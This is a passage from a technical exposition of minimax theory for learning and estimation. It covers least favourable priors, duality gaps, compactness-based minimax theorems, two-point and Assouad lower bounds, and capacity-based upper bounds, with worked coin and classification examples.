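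Hoff points out that the least favourable prior for the coin is not unique. The Bayes forecast depends only on the prior's first n + 1 moments, which are the averages of t, t², …, t^(n+1). Any prior with the same first n + 1 moments as Beta(√n/2, √n/2) is therefore also least favourable.

With a single toss, for example, the Beta prior gives t an average of ½ and t² an average of 3/8. A prior that puts equal probability on t = 0.146 and t = 0.854 has the same two averages. Under either prior, the learner should forecast 0.75 after heads and 0.25 after tails, and its excess risk is 1/16. The two priors are therefore equally hard for this learner, even though the first allows every value of t and the second only two.

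The test can also work when the excess risk is not constant. Hoff considers a learner who estimates the difference between two coins' unknown probabilities of heads from n tosses of each. Subtracting one coin's minimax forecast from the other's gives the difference in their numbers of heads divided by n + √n, which is 110 when n = 100. For that n, the rule's excess risk is highest, at about 0.0083, when one coin always lands heads and the other always lands tails.

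The minimax rule divides by n + √(n/2) instead, which is about 107. Its excess risk depends only on the sum of the two probabilities and is largest, at about 0.0044, when they add up to 1. The least favourable prior puts all its weight on pairs with that sum. The minimax rule is a Bayes rule for that prior, so it passes the test even though its excess risk is lower on other pairs.

Some problems have no least favourable prior. Suppose the learner takes n measurements of an unknown quantity θ, which could be any real number, with normally distributed errors of known variance σ². The mean of the measurements has an excess risk of σ²/n for every θ, but it is not a Bayes rule for any prior. Under a normal prior with variance τ², the Bayes excess risk is 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²), which approaches σ²/n as τ grows. The world can therefore bring the Bayes excess risk as close to σ²/n as it likes, but no prior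 reaches it. Hoff proves a version of the test for sequences of priors, which shows that the mean is minimax.

### The prior without the belief

When the duality gap is zero, the minimax excess risk equals the largest Bayes excess risk that any prior can produce. This equality does not require the minimax learner to believe that the world drew w from the least favourable prior. For example, a learner who forecasts (S + 5)/110 after 100 tosses has an excess risk of 0.00207 on every coin, whether or not the coin's bias was drawn from a Beta(5, 5) distribution.

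The IISc notes also describe the prior as a set of Lagrange multipliers. The minimax learner seeks the smallest v for which some algorithm A satisfies e(A, w) ≤ v for every distribution w. This is an optimization problem with one constraint per distribution. The standard method gives each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that measures how much the constraint limits the solution. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a prior, and the best weights form a least favourable prior.

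In the two-coin game with no flips, the weights are ½ and ½. Suppose we subtract 0.02 from the learner's excess risk on the 0.7 coin. The learner can then guess 1 with probability 0.475 instead of 0.5, which improves its guarantee from 0.2 to 0.19. The improvement is half of the 0.02 because the 0.7 coin has a weight of ½. A coin's weight measures how much that coin limits the guarantee, and need not be related to how often the coin turns up.

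## When the order of play does not matter

The two-coin game has no duality gap, while the game in which the players name whole numbers has the largest gap possible. Minimax theorems give conditions under which there is no gap. The oldest applies to games in which both players have finitely many options.

### Finite games

In 1928, John von Neumann proved that if each player has finitely many pure strategies and may randomize among them, it makes no difference who commits first. As Holzman (2023) describes the result in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, such a game has a value v, meaning that one player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least v and the other can keep that payoff from exceeding v, whatever the opponent does.

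A geometric argument shows why this is true for excess risk. Suppose the class W contains k distributions. Each algorithm then has k excess risks, which we can plot as a point in k-dimensional space. Randomizing between two algorithms gives the points on the line segment between their two points, so the plotted points form a convex set. Let v be the minimax excess risk. No algorithm has all k excess risks below v, so the set does not meet the region where every coordinate is less than v.

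That region is also convex, and a flat surface can always separate two convex sets that do not meet. The equation of the surface gives each distribution a weight. The region extends downwards without limit in every coordinate, so no weight is negative, and we can scale the weights to add up to 1 and use them as a prior. Under this prior every algorithm has an average excess risk of at least v, so the world can force v when it moves first.

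This argument requires W to be finite, but the learner can have any number of algorithms.

Statisticians still use the finite theorem to compute estimates. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) reduces the problem of estimating a treatment's average effect to one with finitely many possible states. Solving a convex optimization problem then gives the minimax estimate, and solving its dual gives a least favourable prior.

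With one patient, we can do the calculation by hand. The treatment helps the patient (an effect of 1), harms them (−1) or makes no difference (0). A fair coin decides whether the patient gets it. The result favours the treatment if the patient recovers with it or fails to recover without it. This always happens if the treatment helps, never if it harms, and half the time if it makes no difference.

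The minimax estimate is ½ after a favourable result and −½ after an unfavourable one. Its squared error is ¼ in all three states. The least favourable prior gives probability ¼ to help, ¼ to harm and ½ to no difference. Under this prior, help and no difference are equally likely after a favourable result, so the Bayes estimate is also ½.

Abraham Wald brought von Neumann's theorem into statistics in the 1940s by treating the choice of a statistical method as a game against nature. He had to extend the theorem to games with infinitely many choices, because even a coin's unknown bias can take any value between 0 and 1. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he defined the distance between two of nature's choices as the most that swapping one for the other could change the payoff, whichever method the statistician used. The order of play does not matter if, for every ε > 0, there is a finite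 set of nature's choices such that every other choice is within ε of at least one of them.

Limiting the world to such a selection hardly helps the learner. Suppose the selection comes within 0.001 of every distribution in W. An algorithm's worst excess risk over W is then at most 0.001 more than its worst over the selection. The game on the selection has no gap, so the gap in the full game is at most 0.001. The same argument works for any smaller positive number, so the gap is zero.

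### Guess the larger number

In "guess the larger number", each player names a whole number and the larger one wins. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) uses it as its standard example of a game without a value. As in the version in the IISc notes, whoever commits second can name a number that the other player's draw will almost never reach. For example, if Alice names m with probability 1/2^m, Bob wins more than 99.9% of the time by naming 11.

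We can't work out who should win the uncapped game by capping the numbers. Suppose Alice wins ties. If both players can name numbers up to a million, Alice always wins by naming a million, but if Bob can go one higher, he always wins. Each capped game has a value, by von Neumann's theorem, but that value depends entirely on the caps.

We could also let Alice name ∞, which beats every whole number. She can now commit first and still win, so the gap disappears. But suppose ∞ loses to every whole number instead. Alice's options still include a limit for the sequence 1, 2, 3, ..., but her payoff drops from 1 to 0 at that limit. The new option doesn't help her, so the gap is as large as before. Removing the gap in this way requires that the limit be available and that the payoff not drop there.

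### The theorem for excess risk

Compactness generalizes the requirement that limits be available. A set is compact if every infinite sequence of its members has a subsequence that closes in on some member of the set. The numbers from 0 to 1 are compact if we include both ends, but not if we leave out 0, because ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on close in on 0. The whole numbers are not compact either, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3 and so on closes in on anything. For any distance we choose, a compact set has finitely many members such that every other member is within that distance of at least one of them.

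Theorem 1 of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues applies this idea to the excess-risk game. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and some number B and that the class W is compact in total variation distance. Under these assumptions, the duality gap is zero when the world may use any prior on W and the learner may randomize over all algorithms.

Their proof relies on a general minimax theorem from a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, also use this theorem and compare it with Sion's minimax theorem, which needs weaker forms of continuity and convexity. For a payoff that is linear in each player's choice, the textbook theorem requires that

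- both players choose from convex sets,
- one of the two sets is compact, and
- the payoff is bounded and changes continuously with the choice made from the compact set.

Randomizing makes expected excess risk linear in the prior and in the learner's mixed strategy, even when excess risk depends on w in a complicated way. If the world flips a coin to decide between two priors, an algorithm's average excess risk is the mean of its averages under the two priors. Likewise, if the learner flips a coin to decide between two algorithms, its average excess risk is the mean of the two algorithms' averages. Both sets of mixed strategies are convex, because a mixture of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution.

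Next, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues use a standard result that if W is compact, so is the set of priors on W. The result requires a distance under which two priors are close if one can be turned into the other by moving most of its probability a short way within W. For example, suppose one prior puts all its probability on the coin's bias being 0.701 and another puts it all on 0.7. The total variation distance between these priors is 1, but they should count as close because the coins are nearly the same. Compactness carries over because W can be divided into finitely many small pieces. A prior is then described closely enough by the probability it gives each piece, and these lists of probabilities form a compact set.

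The remaining condition is continuity. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that for any algorithm A and any two distributions w and w′,

|e(A, w) − e(A, w′)| ≤ B(n + 2) × TV(w, w′),

where TV is the total variation distance. The learner's expected loss depends on n + 1 independent draws, n for training and one for the test. We can generate draws from w and w′ together so that each pair differs with probability only TV(w, w′). The probability that any of the n + 1 pairs differ is then at most n + 1 times as large, and a difference changes the loss by at most B. This accounts for B(n + 1) of the bound.

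The last B comes from subtracting the benchmark, the expected loss of the best predictor. The benchmark is continuous, even though the best predictor can change abruptly. For example, as a coin's bias goes from 0.49 to 0.51, the best guess switches from 0 to 1, but its error rate is 0.49 at both values.

A short lemma proves this in general. The best predictor for w′ can also be used under w, so the benchmark for w is at most that predictor's expected loss under w. That loss differs from the predictor's expected loss under w′, which is the benchmark for w′, by at most B × TV(w, w′). Exchanging w and w′ gives the bound in the other direction. The benchmark does not depend on the algorithm, so the proof for expected loss extends to excess risk with only this lemma added.

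The bound can be very loose. Copying one flip has an excess risk of 0.12 on a coin with bias 0.7 and about 0.1218 on one with bias 0.71, a difference of 0.0018, while the bound allows 0.03. But the bound has the same constant for every algorithm, including those whose output changes erratically with the data, so the theorem needs no condition on the learner. If every distribution in W is within a small total variation distance of one of finitely many distributions, those distributions are also close to W in Wald's sense, and his argument shows directly that the gap is zero.

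That argument does not need W to contain its limits. Compactness also guarantees that a least favourable prior exists, because the Bayes excess risk reaches its maximum on a compact set of priors. A minimax algorithm may still not exist, but some algorithms have worst-case excess risk arbitrarily close to the minimax value.

### Which classes are compact

For example, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show that normal distributions with mean zero form a compact class if their covariance matrices lie between two fixed limits, the lower of which rules out zero variance. In one dimension, the variance could range from 1 to 4.

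Without the lower limit, the class would include normal distributions with standard deviations of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. The total variation distance between any two of these is at least 0.79, so no subsequence converges. Removing the upper limit causes the same problem with standard deviations of 1, 10, 100 and so on.

The normal example follows from the paper's more general Theorem 4. A family of distributions with densities is compact in total variation if its parameters form a compact set and the density at each point changes continuously with the parameters. The theorem also requires an integrable function that bounds the difference between any two densities, but Scheffé's lemma, a standard result, makes this unnecessary. Theorem 2 states the minimax equality directly for families with bounded, continuous densities on bounded data.

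Theorem 3 covers realizable classification, where each distribution consists of an input distribution and a rule that labels the inputs. The class of these distributions is compact if the input distributions form a compact set and their densities share an upper bound, and if the labelling rules form a compact set under a distance that depends on how much of the input space two rules label differently.

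For example, suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the rules are "yes if x is at least c", with c between 0 and 1. Two rules disagree only on inputs between their thresholds, so the total variation distance between their distributions equals the distance between the thresholds. The class is therefore compact.

Now suppose rule k instead labels x by the k-th digit of its binary expansion. Any two rules disagree on half of the inputs, so the class is not compact, but the gap is still zero. The learner can guarantee an excess risk of ½ by guessing at random. If the world draws k uniformly from a large enough range, many rules still fit the learner's n examples, and about half of them give each answer on a new input. The world can therefore force an excess risk arbitrarily close to ½.

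Similarly, the normal-mean problem in Hoff's notes has no gap, even though it has no least favourable prior. Compactness is sufficient for a zero gap, but not necessary.

Because of its limit on input densities, Theorem 3 does not cover the usual setting for guarantees based on VC dimension, in which every input distribution is allowed. On a continuous range of inputs, these include distributions that always produce the same input, and any two that produce different inputs are at total variation distance 1.

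This matters less for data on a computer. If each example can take only finitely many values, as when we record measurements to a fixed number of digits over a bounded range, a distribution is a finite list of probabilities. Finitely many such lists can approximate all the others, so with bounded loss there is no gap for any class W. The value may still depend on where we set the limits, as in the capped number game.

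An alternative is to use a distance that makes more classes compact, such as the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. A distribution that always gives 0.5 and one that always gives 0.501 are at Wasserstein distance 0.001, although their total variation distance is 1. However, fewer payoffs are continuous under the Wasserstein distance, because a small change in an input can change the distribution only slightly but change the algorithm's prediction completely.

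Theorem 16 of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proves the minimax equality for classes that are compact in Wasserstein distance. It allows unbounded losses as long as the excess risk is bounded. Unlike Theorem 1, it restricts the learner's algorithms, by requiring the learner's expected loss to change at a limited rate as the training data and the test example change. The best predictor's loss must also change at a limited rate with the test example. A classifier with a sharp boundary breaks this limit under zero-one loss, because its loss can jump from 0 to 1 when an input crosses the boundary.

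### Games that one side wins and the other loses

Hanneke and colleagues replace compactness with a condition on the table of payoffs. Their games end in a win or a loss, so every entry is 1 or 0. In "guess the larger number", the 1s form a triangle that goes on forever. Their theorem says that a win-or-lose game has no gap if there is a limit to the size of the triangles formed by selecting rows and columns from its table. The theorem allows infinitely many options and needs no notion of distance between them.

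The order of play can matter for threshold rules, which answer "yes" if x is at least c, where x and c are positive whole numbers. The learner picks c and the world picks an input and its label, and either may choose at random. If the learner commits first, the world can choose an input above almost any c the learner might draw and label it "no", so the learner errs with probability close to 1. If the world commits first, the learner can set c = 1 and get every "yes" right, or set c very high and get almost every "no" right. One of these choices errs at most about half the time, so the world can force an error probability of only ½.

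The gap is therefore ½, even though the class has VC dimension 1. The gap disappears if the learner may also use the rule "always no", since choosing at random between "always yes" and "always no" is wrong half the time on any example.

So a finite VC dimension is not enough, but a finite Littlestone dimension is. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the world can force on the best deterministic learner in online prediction when some rule in the class fits all the labels. Hanneke and colleagues explain that a finite Littlestone dimension limits the size of the triangles, so their theorem applies to the game in which the learner picks a rule from such a class and the world picks a labelled example.

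Holzman's sharper result identifies the win-or-lose games that have no gap even after one removes any of either player's options. They are exactly the games in which no selection of rows and columns gives a complete copy of "guess the larger number". Hanneke and colleagues had proved this only for tables with finite VC dimension. Holzman's theorem rules out a gap, for example, in a table made of separate triangles of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, with 0 everywhere else. The triangles can be arbitrarily large, but the table does not contain an infinite one.

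The part about removing options is needed because a game can contain "guess the larger number" and still have a value, as does the version in which Alice may name a winning ∞. Holzman also gives a sufficient condition for a single game in which each player's options can be listed in a sequence. The condition uses an enlarged set of options for one player, which also includes every option that would win only where an existing one already wins. These additions cannot help that player. The game has no gap if, for every infinite sequence of better and better options in the enlarged set, some option in the set is at least as good as all of them.

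These theorems show that compactness is one way to rule out an endless contest of ever larger numbers. When the payoffs are win-or-lose, one can also rule it out by inspecting the payoff table. The theorems do not apply directly to the excess-risk game, whose payoffs can lie between 0 and 1.

### Priors that are only finitely additive

Another approach is to give the world more priors. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive probability must satisfy this rule only for finitely many events, so it can give every whole number probability 0 and the set of all whole numbers probability 1. Holzman mentions a line of work, including Yanovskaya's, that allows mixed strategies of this kind.

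Alice could use such a distribution in "guess the larger number". For any number Bob names, only finitely many numbers are less than or equal to it, so Alice's number is larger with probability 1. She can now commit first and win, as she could with ∞.

The same approach works for every game with bounded excess risk. The finitely additive priors on any class W form a compact set if two priors count as close when they give bounded functions similar averages. Each algorithm's average excess risk is then continuous in the prior by definition, so the general minimax theorem applies and the gap is zero for every W.

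These distributions cause a problem if both players use them. For each number Bob might name, Alice wins with probability 1, so averaging over Bob's numbers gives her a win probability of 1. But for each number Alice might name, Bob wins with probability 1, so averaging over Alice's numbers gives her a win probability of 0. The expected payoff therefore depends on which average we take first, just as it previously depended on who moved first. To avoid this, we can restrict the learner to ordinary random draws, but then the two players no longer have the same kinds of strategy.

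Under these priors, an overall probability can also lie outside the range of the conditional probabilities it is supposed to average, as it does in this example, so a Bayesian who updates on data can get inconsistent answers. No procedure can draw a whole number from such a prior, either. The minimax equality holds when these priors are allowed, but the prior in it no longer describes a process that draws w and generates data from it.

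### Exchanging the order in every round

In online prediction, the learner and the world alternate for T rounds, so the minimax regret involves T nested pairs of minimizations and maximizations. *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) shows how to swap the minimization and maximization in every round.

The argument starts with the last round. As with priors, letting the world choose a distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome doesn't change the value of the game when the world moves second. With the earlier rounds fixed, the last round is an ordinary zero-sum game, so by the minimax theorem the value is also the same if the world announces its distribution before the learner predicts.

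Now they move back one round. The learner's earlier prediction has already added its loss to the total, and it has no effect on what the world should do in the last round. The earlier round is therefore also an ordinary game, with a payoff that is still convex in the learner's prediction, and the same theorem applies. Repeating this for every round gives

minimax regret = max over p of E[ Σₜ min over f of E(ℓ(Zₜ, f) | earlier outcomes) − min over f of Σₜ ℓ(Zₜ, f) ],

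where p is the joint distribution of the outcomes Z₁, …, Z_T and ℓ(z, f) is the loss of prediction f on outcome z. The first sum is the expected loss of a learner who knows the distribution of each outcome before predicting it. The second is the loss of the best single prediction in hindsight.

For example, suppose the outcomes are 0 or 1, and the learner chooses the probability of guessing 1. If the world tosses a fair coin in each of two rounds, any learner has an expected loss of ½ per round, or 1 in total. The best fixed guess has a loss of 0 if the tosses agree and 1 if they differ, which averages ½. The world can therefore force a regret of ½.

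The learner can also guarantee a regret of ½ by guessing at random in the first round and repeating the first outcome in the second. Its expected loss is ½ if the outcomes agree and 1½ if they differ, which in both cases is ½ more than the loss of the best fixed guess. With 1,000 rounds, fair coins are still the world's best choice, and the minimax regret is about 12.6.

Here the world announces something more complicated than a prior on W, because the distribution in each round may depend on all the earlier outcomes. Abernethy and colleagues find that in some problems, independent draws from one distribution force much less regret than the dependent process that forces the most.

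Either player's set of choices can be the compact one. Abernethy and colleagues assume that the learner's predictions form a compact convex set and that the loss is convex in the prediction, though they note that convexity is unnecessary if the learner may randomize. Wu and colleagues prove a version in which the learner sees an input before each prediction, and assume instead that the distributions over inputs and outcomes form a compact set. They state the one-round exchange without explicitly requiring the payoff to be continuous in the world's distribution, but the losing version of ∞ shows that some such condition is necessary.

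Such an exchange can establish what some learner could achieve without giving an algorithm. Hanneke and colleagues describe a 2015 result in which Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari used a minimax theorem for the repeated game to show that there are good randomized learners that always predict with a rule from the given class. Hanneke and colleagues later constructed such a learner. Its expected regret grows as √(LT), up to logarithmic factors, where L is the Littlestone dimension.

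### Compact sets of parameters in recent work

Statisticians still use the compactness argument for specific problems. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (2026) considers a decision-maker who must choose among options whose value depends on the unknown mean of normally distributed data. The loss is the shortfall from the best choice for the true mean, so it again subtracts a benchmark. The mean and covariance lie in a compact set, and the benchmark changes at a limited rate with the mean. This limit serves the same purpose as the extra lemma of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues.

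*Exact Global Minimax Risk near Nonidentification* (Yang and Wu, 2026) reduces a class of difficult estimation problems to a much simpler one in the large-sample limit. In the simpler problem, the learner sees one normally distributed measurement with known variance and must estimate its mean, which lies in a known closed interval. The loss is squared error.

Since the interval is compact, so is the set of priors on it. Each estimator's expected loss changes continuously with the mean, so the minimax risk equals the largest Bayes risk by Sion's theorem. A least favourable prior therefore exists. Yang and Wu also approximate it as closely as one likes with priors on finitely many points, by moving its probability to the nearest points of a fine grid.

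When the mean is known to lie in an interval at most 2/√3 (about 1.15) standard deviations long, the least favourable prior puts probability ½ on each end. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 and the mean lies between 0 and 1, reporting the measurement itself has an expected squared error of 1, and always answering ½ has a worst case of 0.25. The Bayes estimate for the two-point prior lowers the worst case to about 0.20, the lowest any estimator can achieve.

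For longer intervals, a least favourable prior has to be found by computer. *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (2026) proves that the Bayes risk in this problem is a concave function of the prior, so a prior is least favourable if no small change to it raises the Bayes risk. The Bayes risk also changes at a limited rate as the prior moves in Wasserstein distance. A program can therefore start from any prior and repeatedly adjust it to make the learner's problem harder.

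## Bounding worst-case excess risk with priors

A least favourable prior is often hard to find, even with a computer, so most work in learning theory only bounds the minimax excess risk. We can use priors to bound it from below or above. A lower bound needs only one prior and no minimax theorem. For an upper bound, we have to solve the Bayesian problem for every prior and then use a minimax theorem to exchange the order of play.

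### Lower bounds from a single prior

Because moving second never hurts, the Bayes excess risk under any prior P is a lower bound on the minimax excess risk:

min over A of max over w of e(A, w) ≥ min over A of e(A, P).

Wu and colleagues state this inequality for compact sets of moves, but the proof does not use compactness, so the bound holds even in games where the order of play matters.

A poorly chosen prior gives a weak but still valid bound. In the two-coin game with one flip, a prior that assigns the first coin probability 0.1 gives a lower bound of 0.04 on the minimax excess risk, which is 0.12. If the game has a duality gap, even the best prior gives a bound below the minimax value.

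### Random labels

A good prior for classification makes labels unpredictable on inputs the learner probably won't have seen. Suppose a class of classifiers has VC dimension D, meaning it can label some set of D points in every possible way. The world gives D − 1 of these points probability 1/(n + 1) each and labels them with fair coin flips. The last point gets the remaining probability and always has the label "no". For every outcome of the flips, some classifier in the class fits all the labels, so the problem is realizable.

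The new input is a particular rare point with probability 1/(n + 1). That point is missing from all n examples with probability (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ, which is always more than 1/e. If it is missing, the data say nothing about its label and any prediction is wrong half of the time. Adding up the D − 1 rare points gives

minimax excess risk ≥ (D − 1)/(2e(n + 1)),

provided n is at least D − 2, so that the probabilities fit. For large n this is about (D − 1)/(2en). With D = 10 and n = 10,000, it is 0.00017.

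The no-free-lunch proof in Sutherland's notes uses the same coin flips but makes all the points equally likely. That works when the learner has few examples, but with ten equally likely points and 10,000 examples, the learner would almost certainly see every point and make no errors. The world's best choice is a probability of 1/(n + 1), because a more common point would probably appear in the data and a rarer one would seldom be the new input.

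### Two distributions that are hard to tell apart

The two-point method, which statisticians associate with Lucien Le Cam, uses a prior that puts probability ½ on each of two distributions. Suppose that for any predictor, the excess risks under the two distributions add up to at least Δ. Without data, the learner's average excess risk is then at least Δ/2. Data help only to the extent that the two distributions produce different samples, so

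minimax excess risk ≥ (Δ/2)(1 − TVₙ),

where TVₙ is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the whole sample.

For the 0.7 and 0.3 coins, Δ is 0.4. The distance TVₙ is 0 with no flips, 0.4 with one and 0.568 with three, which gives bounds of 0.2, 0.12 and 0.0864. These bounds equal the minimax values found earlier, because the even prior is least favourable in this game.

If the two distributions always produce identical samples, more data cannot help. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) studies a case in which a language model labels data by following written instructions. An instruction to mark comments as toxic or safe may not specify whether sarcastic attacks count as toxic. If the labelling process is the same whichever reading the designer intended, the labels cannot show which one it was.

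Wherever the two readings differ, a classifier must disagree with at least one of them. Its error rates under the two readings therefore add up to at least the probability that the readings differ. If they differ on 10% of comments, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 5%, however many labels it sees. A learner that picks one of the two readings at random has an expected error rate of exactly 5% under either.

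The limit is higher when an input has more than two plausible labels. Anahtarci counts a label as admissible if the language model gives it at least a chosen probability, and allows the true labelling to use any admissible label at each input. The minimax error rate is the average of 1 − 1/k(x), where k(x) is the number of admissible labels for x. If 10% of inputs have three admissible labels and the rest have one, the rate is about 6.7%. The learner achieves this rate by guessing uniformly among the admissible labels, and the least favourable prior makes each of them equally likely.

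How far this applies to a real task depends on whether the admissible labellings match what a designer might mean. In a test on Qwen 2.5-3B, one wording of an instruction gave a positive limit and a paraphrase gave a limit of zero. Anahtarci also wrote out two explicit readings, but the resulting labels were not admissible often enough on new inputs for the limit to apply to them. A labelling that switches between readings from one input to the next may be admissible even though no person would intend it.

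### Many two-point problems at once

The random-label argument splits into D − 1 two-point problems, one for each hidden label. Statisticians call this approach Assouad's method. It also works when the labels are noisy.

Suppose the D points are equally likely, and each has its own coin that produces the label 1 with probability (1 + δ)/2 or (1 − δ)/2. The world picks between these at random for each point. Guessing the less likely label at a point has an excess risk of δ. Each point appears about n/D times in the data, so the total variation distance between its two possible samples is at most about δ√(n/D). The two-point bound then says that the excess risk is at least about

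(δ/2)(1 − δ√(n/D)).

The bound is largest at δ = ½√(D/n), where it equals ⅛√(D/n). With D = 10 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.004, more than twenty times the bound for the realizable case. The bound also shrinks more slowly with noise. Four times as much data only halves it, while the realizable bound falls by a factor of about four.

### From every prior to one learner

An upper bound on average excess risk under one prior does not bound the worst case, because a learner that does well under that prior may do badly on distributions to which the prior gives little weight. But suppose that for every prior, some learner has an average excess risk of at most v. Then the maximin excess risk is at most v. If the duality gap is zero, the minimax excess risk is also at most v, so for any ε > 0, a single learner, possibly randomized, has excess risk at most v + ε on every distribution in the class.

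The second step fails in the whole-number game, where the maximin value is 0 and the minimax value is 1. The argument below therefore assumes a class for which the exchange is valid, such as a finite or compact one.

We now need a bound on the Bayes excess risk that holds for every prior. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues take theirs from Xu and Raginsky, who start with log loss. Under log loss, the learner assigns a probability to each possible output, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the output that occurs. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was ½ and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

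The best forecast under this loss is the learner's own posterior probability for each output. Its expected loss is the learner's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about Y. An omniscient forecaster who knows W has a smaller entropy, and the difference is by definition a mutual information:

Bayes excess risk under log loss = I(W; Y | X, Zⁿ).

This is the average amount that learning the true distribution would still tell the learner about the next output, given the new input and the n examples. Call it I for short. Theorem 5 of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues collects three results that use I to bound the Bayes excess risk under other losses:

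- For any loss between 0 and B, it is at most B√(I/2).
- For squared loss, it is at most 2BI if the squared length of every output is at most B.
- For a loss between 0 and B in a realizable problem, it is at most 3BI.

The first bound comes from a learner that draws a candidate W′ from its posterior and predicts as if W′ were the true distribution. Given the data, W′ and the true W have the same posterior distribution, but the output Y is drawn from W and is independent of W′. The extra loss is therefore at most B times the total variation distance between the joint distributions of (W, Y) and (W′, Y). This distance is at most √(I/2) by Pinsker's inequality.

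For squared loss, the excess risk is the average squared distance between the learner's forecast and the omniscient one. That distance is at most 2√B times a total variation distance, so its square is at most 4B times the squared total variation distance.

In a realizable problem, W and X determine the label, so I equals the learner's entropy about the label. A learner who is 99% sure of a yes-or-no label has an entropy of 0.056 nats and a 1% chance of error. For two labels under zero-one loss, the best guess errs with probability at most 0.72 times the entropy in nats. Xu and Raginsky state this bound with a constant of ½, which is correct for entropy in bits. For other bounded losses, they lower the constant from 3 to 1/log 2, about 1.44.

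These bounds can be close to the true value. For the two coins with an even prior and no flips, I is 0.082 nats, so the first bound is 0.203, and the true value is 0.2. After one flip, I falls to 0.069 and the bound falls to 0.186, but the true value is only 0.12.

### Channel capacity

I is difficult to calculate for every prior, but I(W; Zⁿ), the information the whole sample gives about W, is often easier to bound. On average, each output gives no more new information about W than the one before it, because the learner already knows more about W by then. The next output therefore gives at most the average for the first n, so I is at most I(W; Zⁿ)/n.

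The largest value of I(W; Zⁿ) over all priors is the channel capacity, κₙ. The name comes from communication theory, where capacity limits how much a sender can communicate to a receiver. Here, the sender would choose w and the receiver would see only the sample. The capacity depends on the class of distributions but not on any particular prior or learner.

Theorem 6 of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues replaces I by κₙ/n in the three bounds and then exchanges the order of play. The minimax excess risk is therefore at most

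- B√(κₙ/(2n)) for any loss between 0 and B,
- 2Bκₙ/n for squared loss, and
- 3Bκₙ/n in realizable problems.

Suppose a class contains 1,024 distributions, the sample has 1,000 examples and the loss is zero-one. Identifying one of the distributions takes at most log 1,024, or 6.93 nats, under any prior. The minimax excess risk is therefore at most 3 × 6.93/1,000, or about 0.021, if the problem is realizable, and at most √(6.93/2,000), or about 0.059, in general. For binary labels, replacing the constant 3 with 0.72 lowers the realizable bound to about 0.005. Because the class is finite, the minimax exchange needs no further conditions.

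The number of distributions matters only through its logarithm. With about a million distributions instead of 1,024, the first two bounds rise only to 0.042 and 0.083.

An infinite class can also have finite capacity, because a limited sample is not enough to distinguish between very similar distributions. For smooth families with d parameters, capacity grows as (d/2) log n. For the coin of unknown bias, it is about 2 nats after 100 tosses.

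For that coin, we can count heads as ½ and tails as −½ instead of 1 and 0, which leaves every squared error unchanged and makes B equal to ¼. The bound is then about 0.010, while the exact minimax excess risk is 0.00207.

Most of the difference comes from using the average information in the first 100 tosses instead of the information in the next toss. According to *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026), the largest possible value of I for a smooth family is about d/(2n), or 0.005 here. Using this figure directly would lower the bound to about 0.0025.

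### Log loss and capacity

Suppose the learner forecasts n outcomes in sequence under log loss and adds up its excess losses. For any prior, the smallest average total is I(W; Zⁿ), the sum of the information that each outcome provides. The minimax total is exactly the capacity, which is the largest value of I(W; Zⁿ) over all priors. Haussler and Opper (1996) give the general theorem in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*.

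This is the redundancy-capacity theorem. Its name comes from data compression, where log loss corresponds to the length of a coded message and excess risk to the redundancy, the extra length needed because the coder does not know the source. Haussler and Opper credit special cases to Gallager and to Davisson and Leon-Garcia, and note that the general result follows fairly easily from an early paper by Le Cam.

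The two coins make it easy to check. Before any data, a learner who gives heads probability ½ has an excess log loss on the 0.7 coin of

0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) = 0.082 nats,

and the same on the 0.3 coin. The even prior has a Bayes excess risk of 0.082 nats, so neither side can do better. This is also the capacity of a channel that transmits one yes-or-no signal and flips it 30% of the time.

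In most learning problems, the learner is judged on one prediction made after a training sample, not on a running total of losses. For these problems, *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) proves that the minimax excess log loss is the largest value of I over all priors. In the two-coin example, the minimax value after one flip is 0.069 nats, which the learner achieves by giving heads probability 0.58 after heads and 0.42 after tails. The theorem also implies that I for any convenient prior is a lower bound on the minimax value.

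The running total for two forecasts is 0.082 + 0.069, or about 0.152 nats. In a smooth family, the information in outcome t is about d/(2t), so the total over n outcomes is about (d/2) log n. Dividing by n gives an average of about (d log n)/(2n), which is log n times the information in the last outcome. This is why bounds based on capacity often contain a factor of log n.

### Upper bounds from the VC dimension

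Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues use the same approach for realizable classification with a class of VC dimension D. Here they only need to count the information that the labels add about W once the inputs are known. This information is at most the entropy of the n labels given the inputs, which is at most the logarithm of the number of ways the class can label n points.

If the class could label the points in all 2ⁿ ways, the bound would be n log 2, and dividing by n would leave a useless constant. The Sauer-Shelah lemma says that a class of VC dimension D can label n points in at most

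C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, D)

ways, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. For n ≥ D, this sum is at most (en/D)^D. Threshold rules, for example, have VC dimension 1 and can label n points in n + 1 ways.

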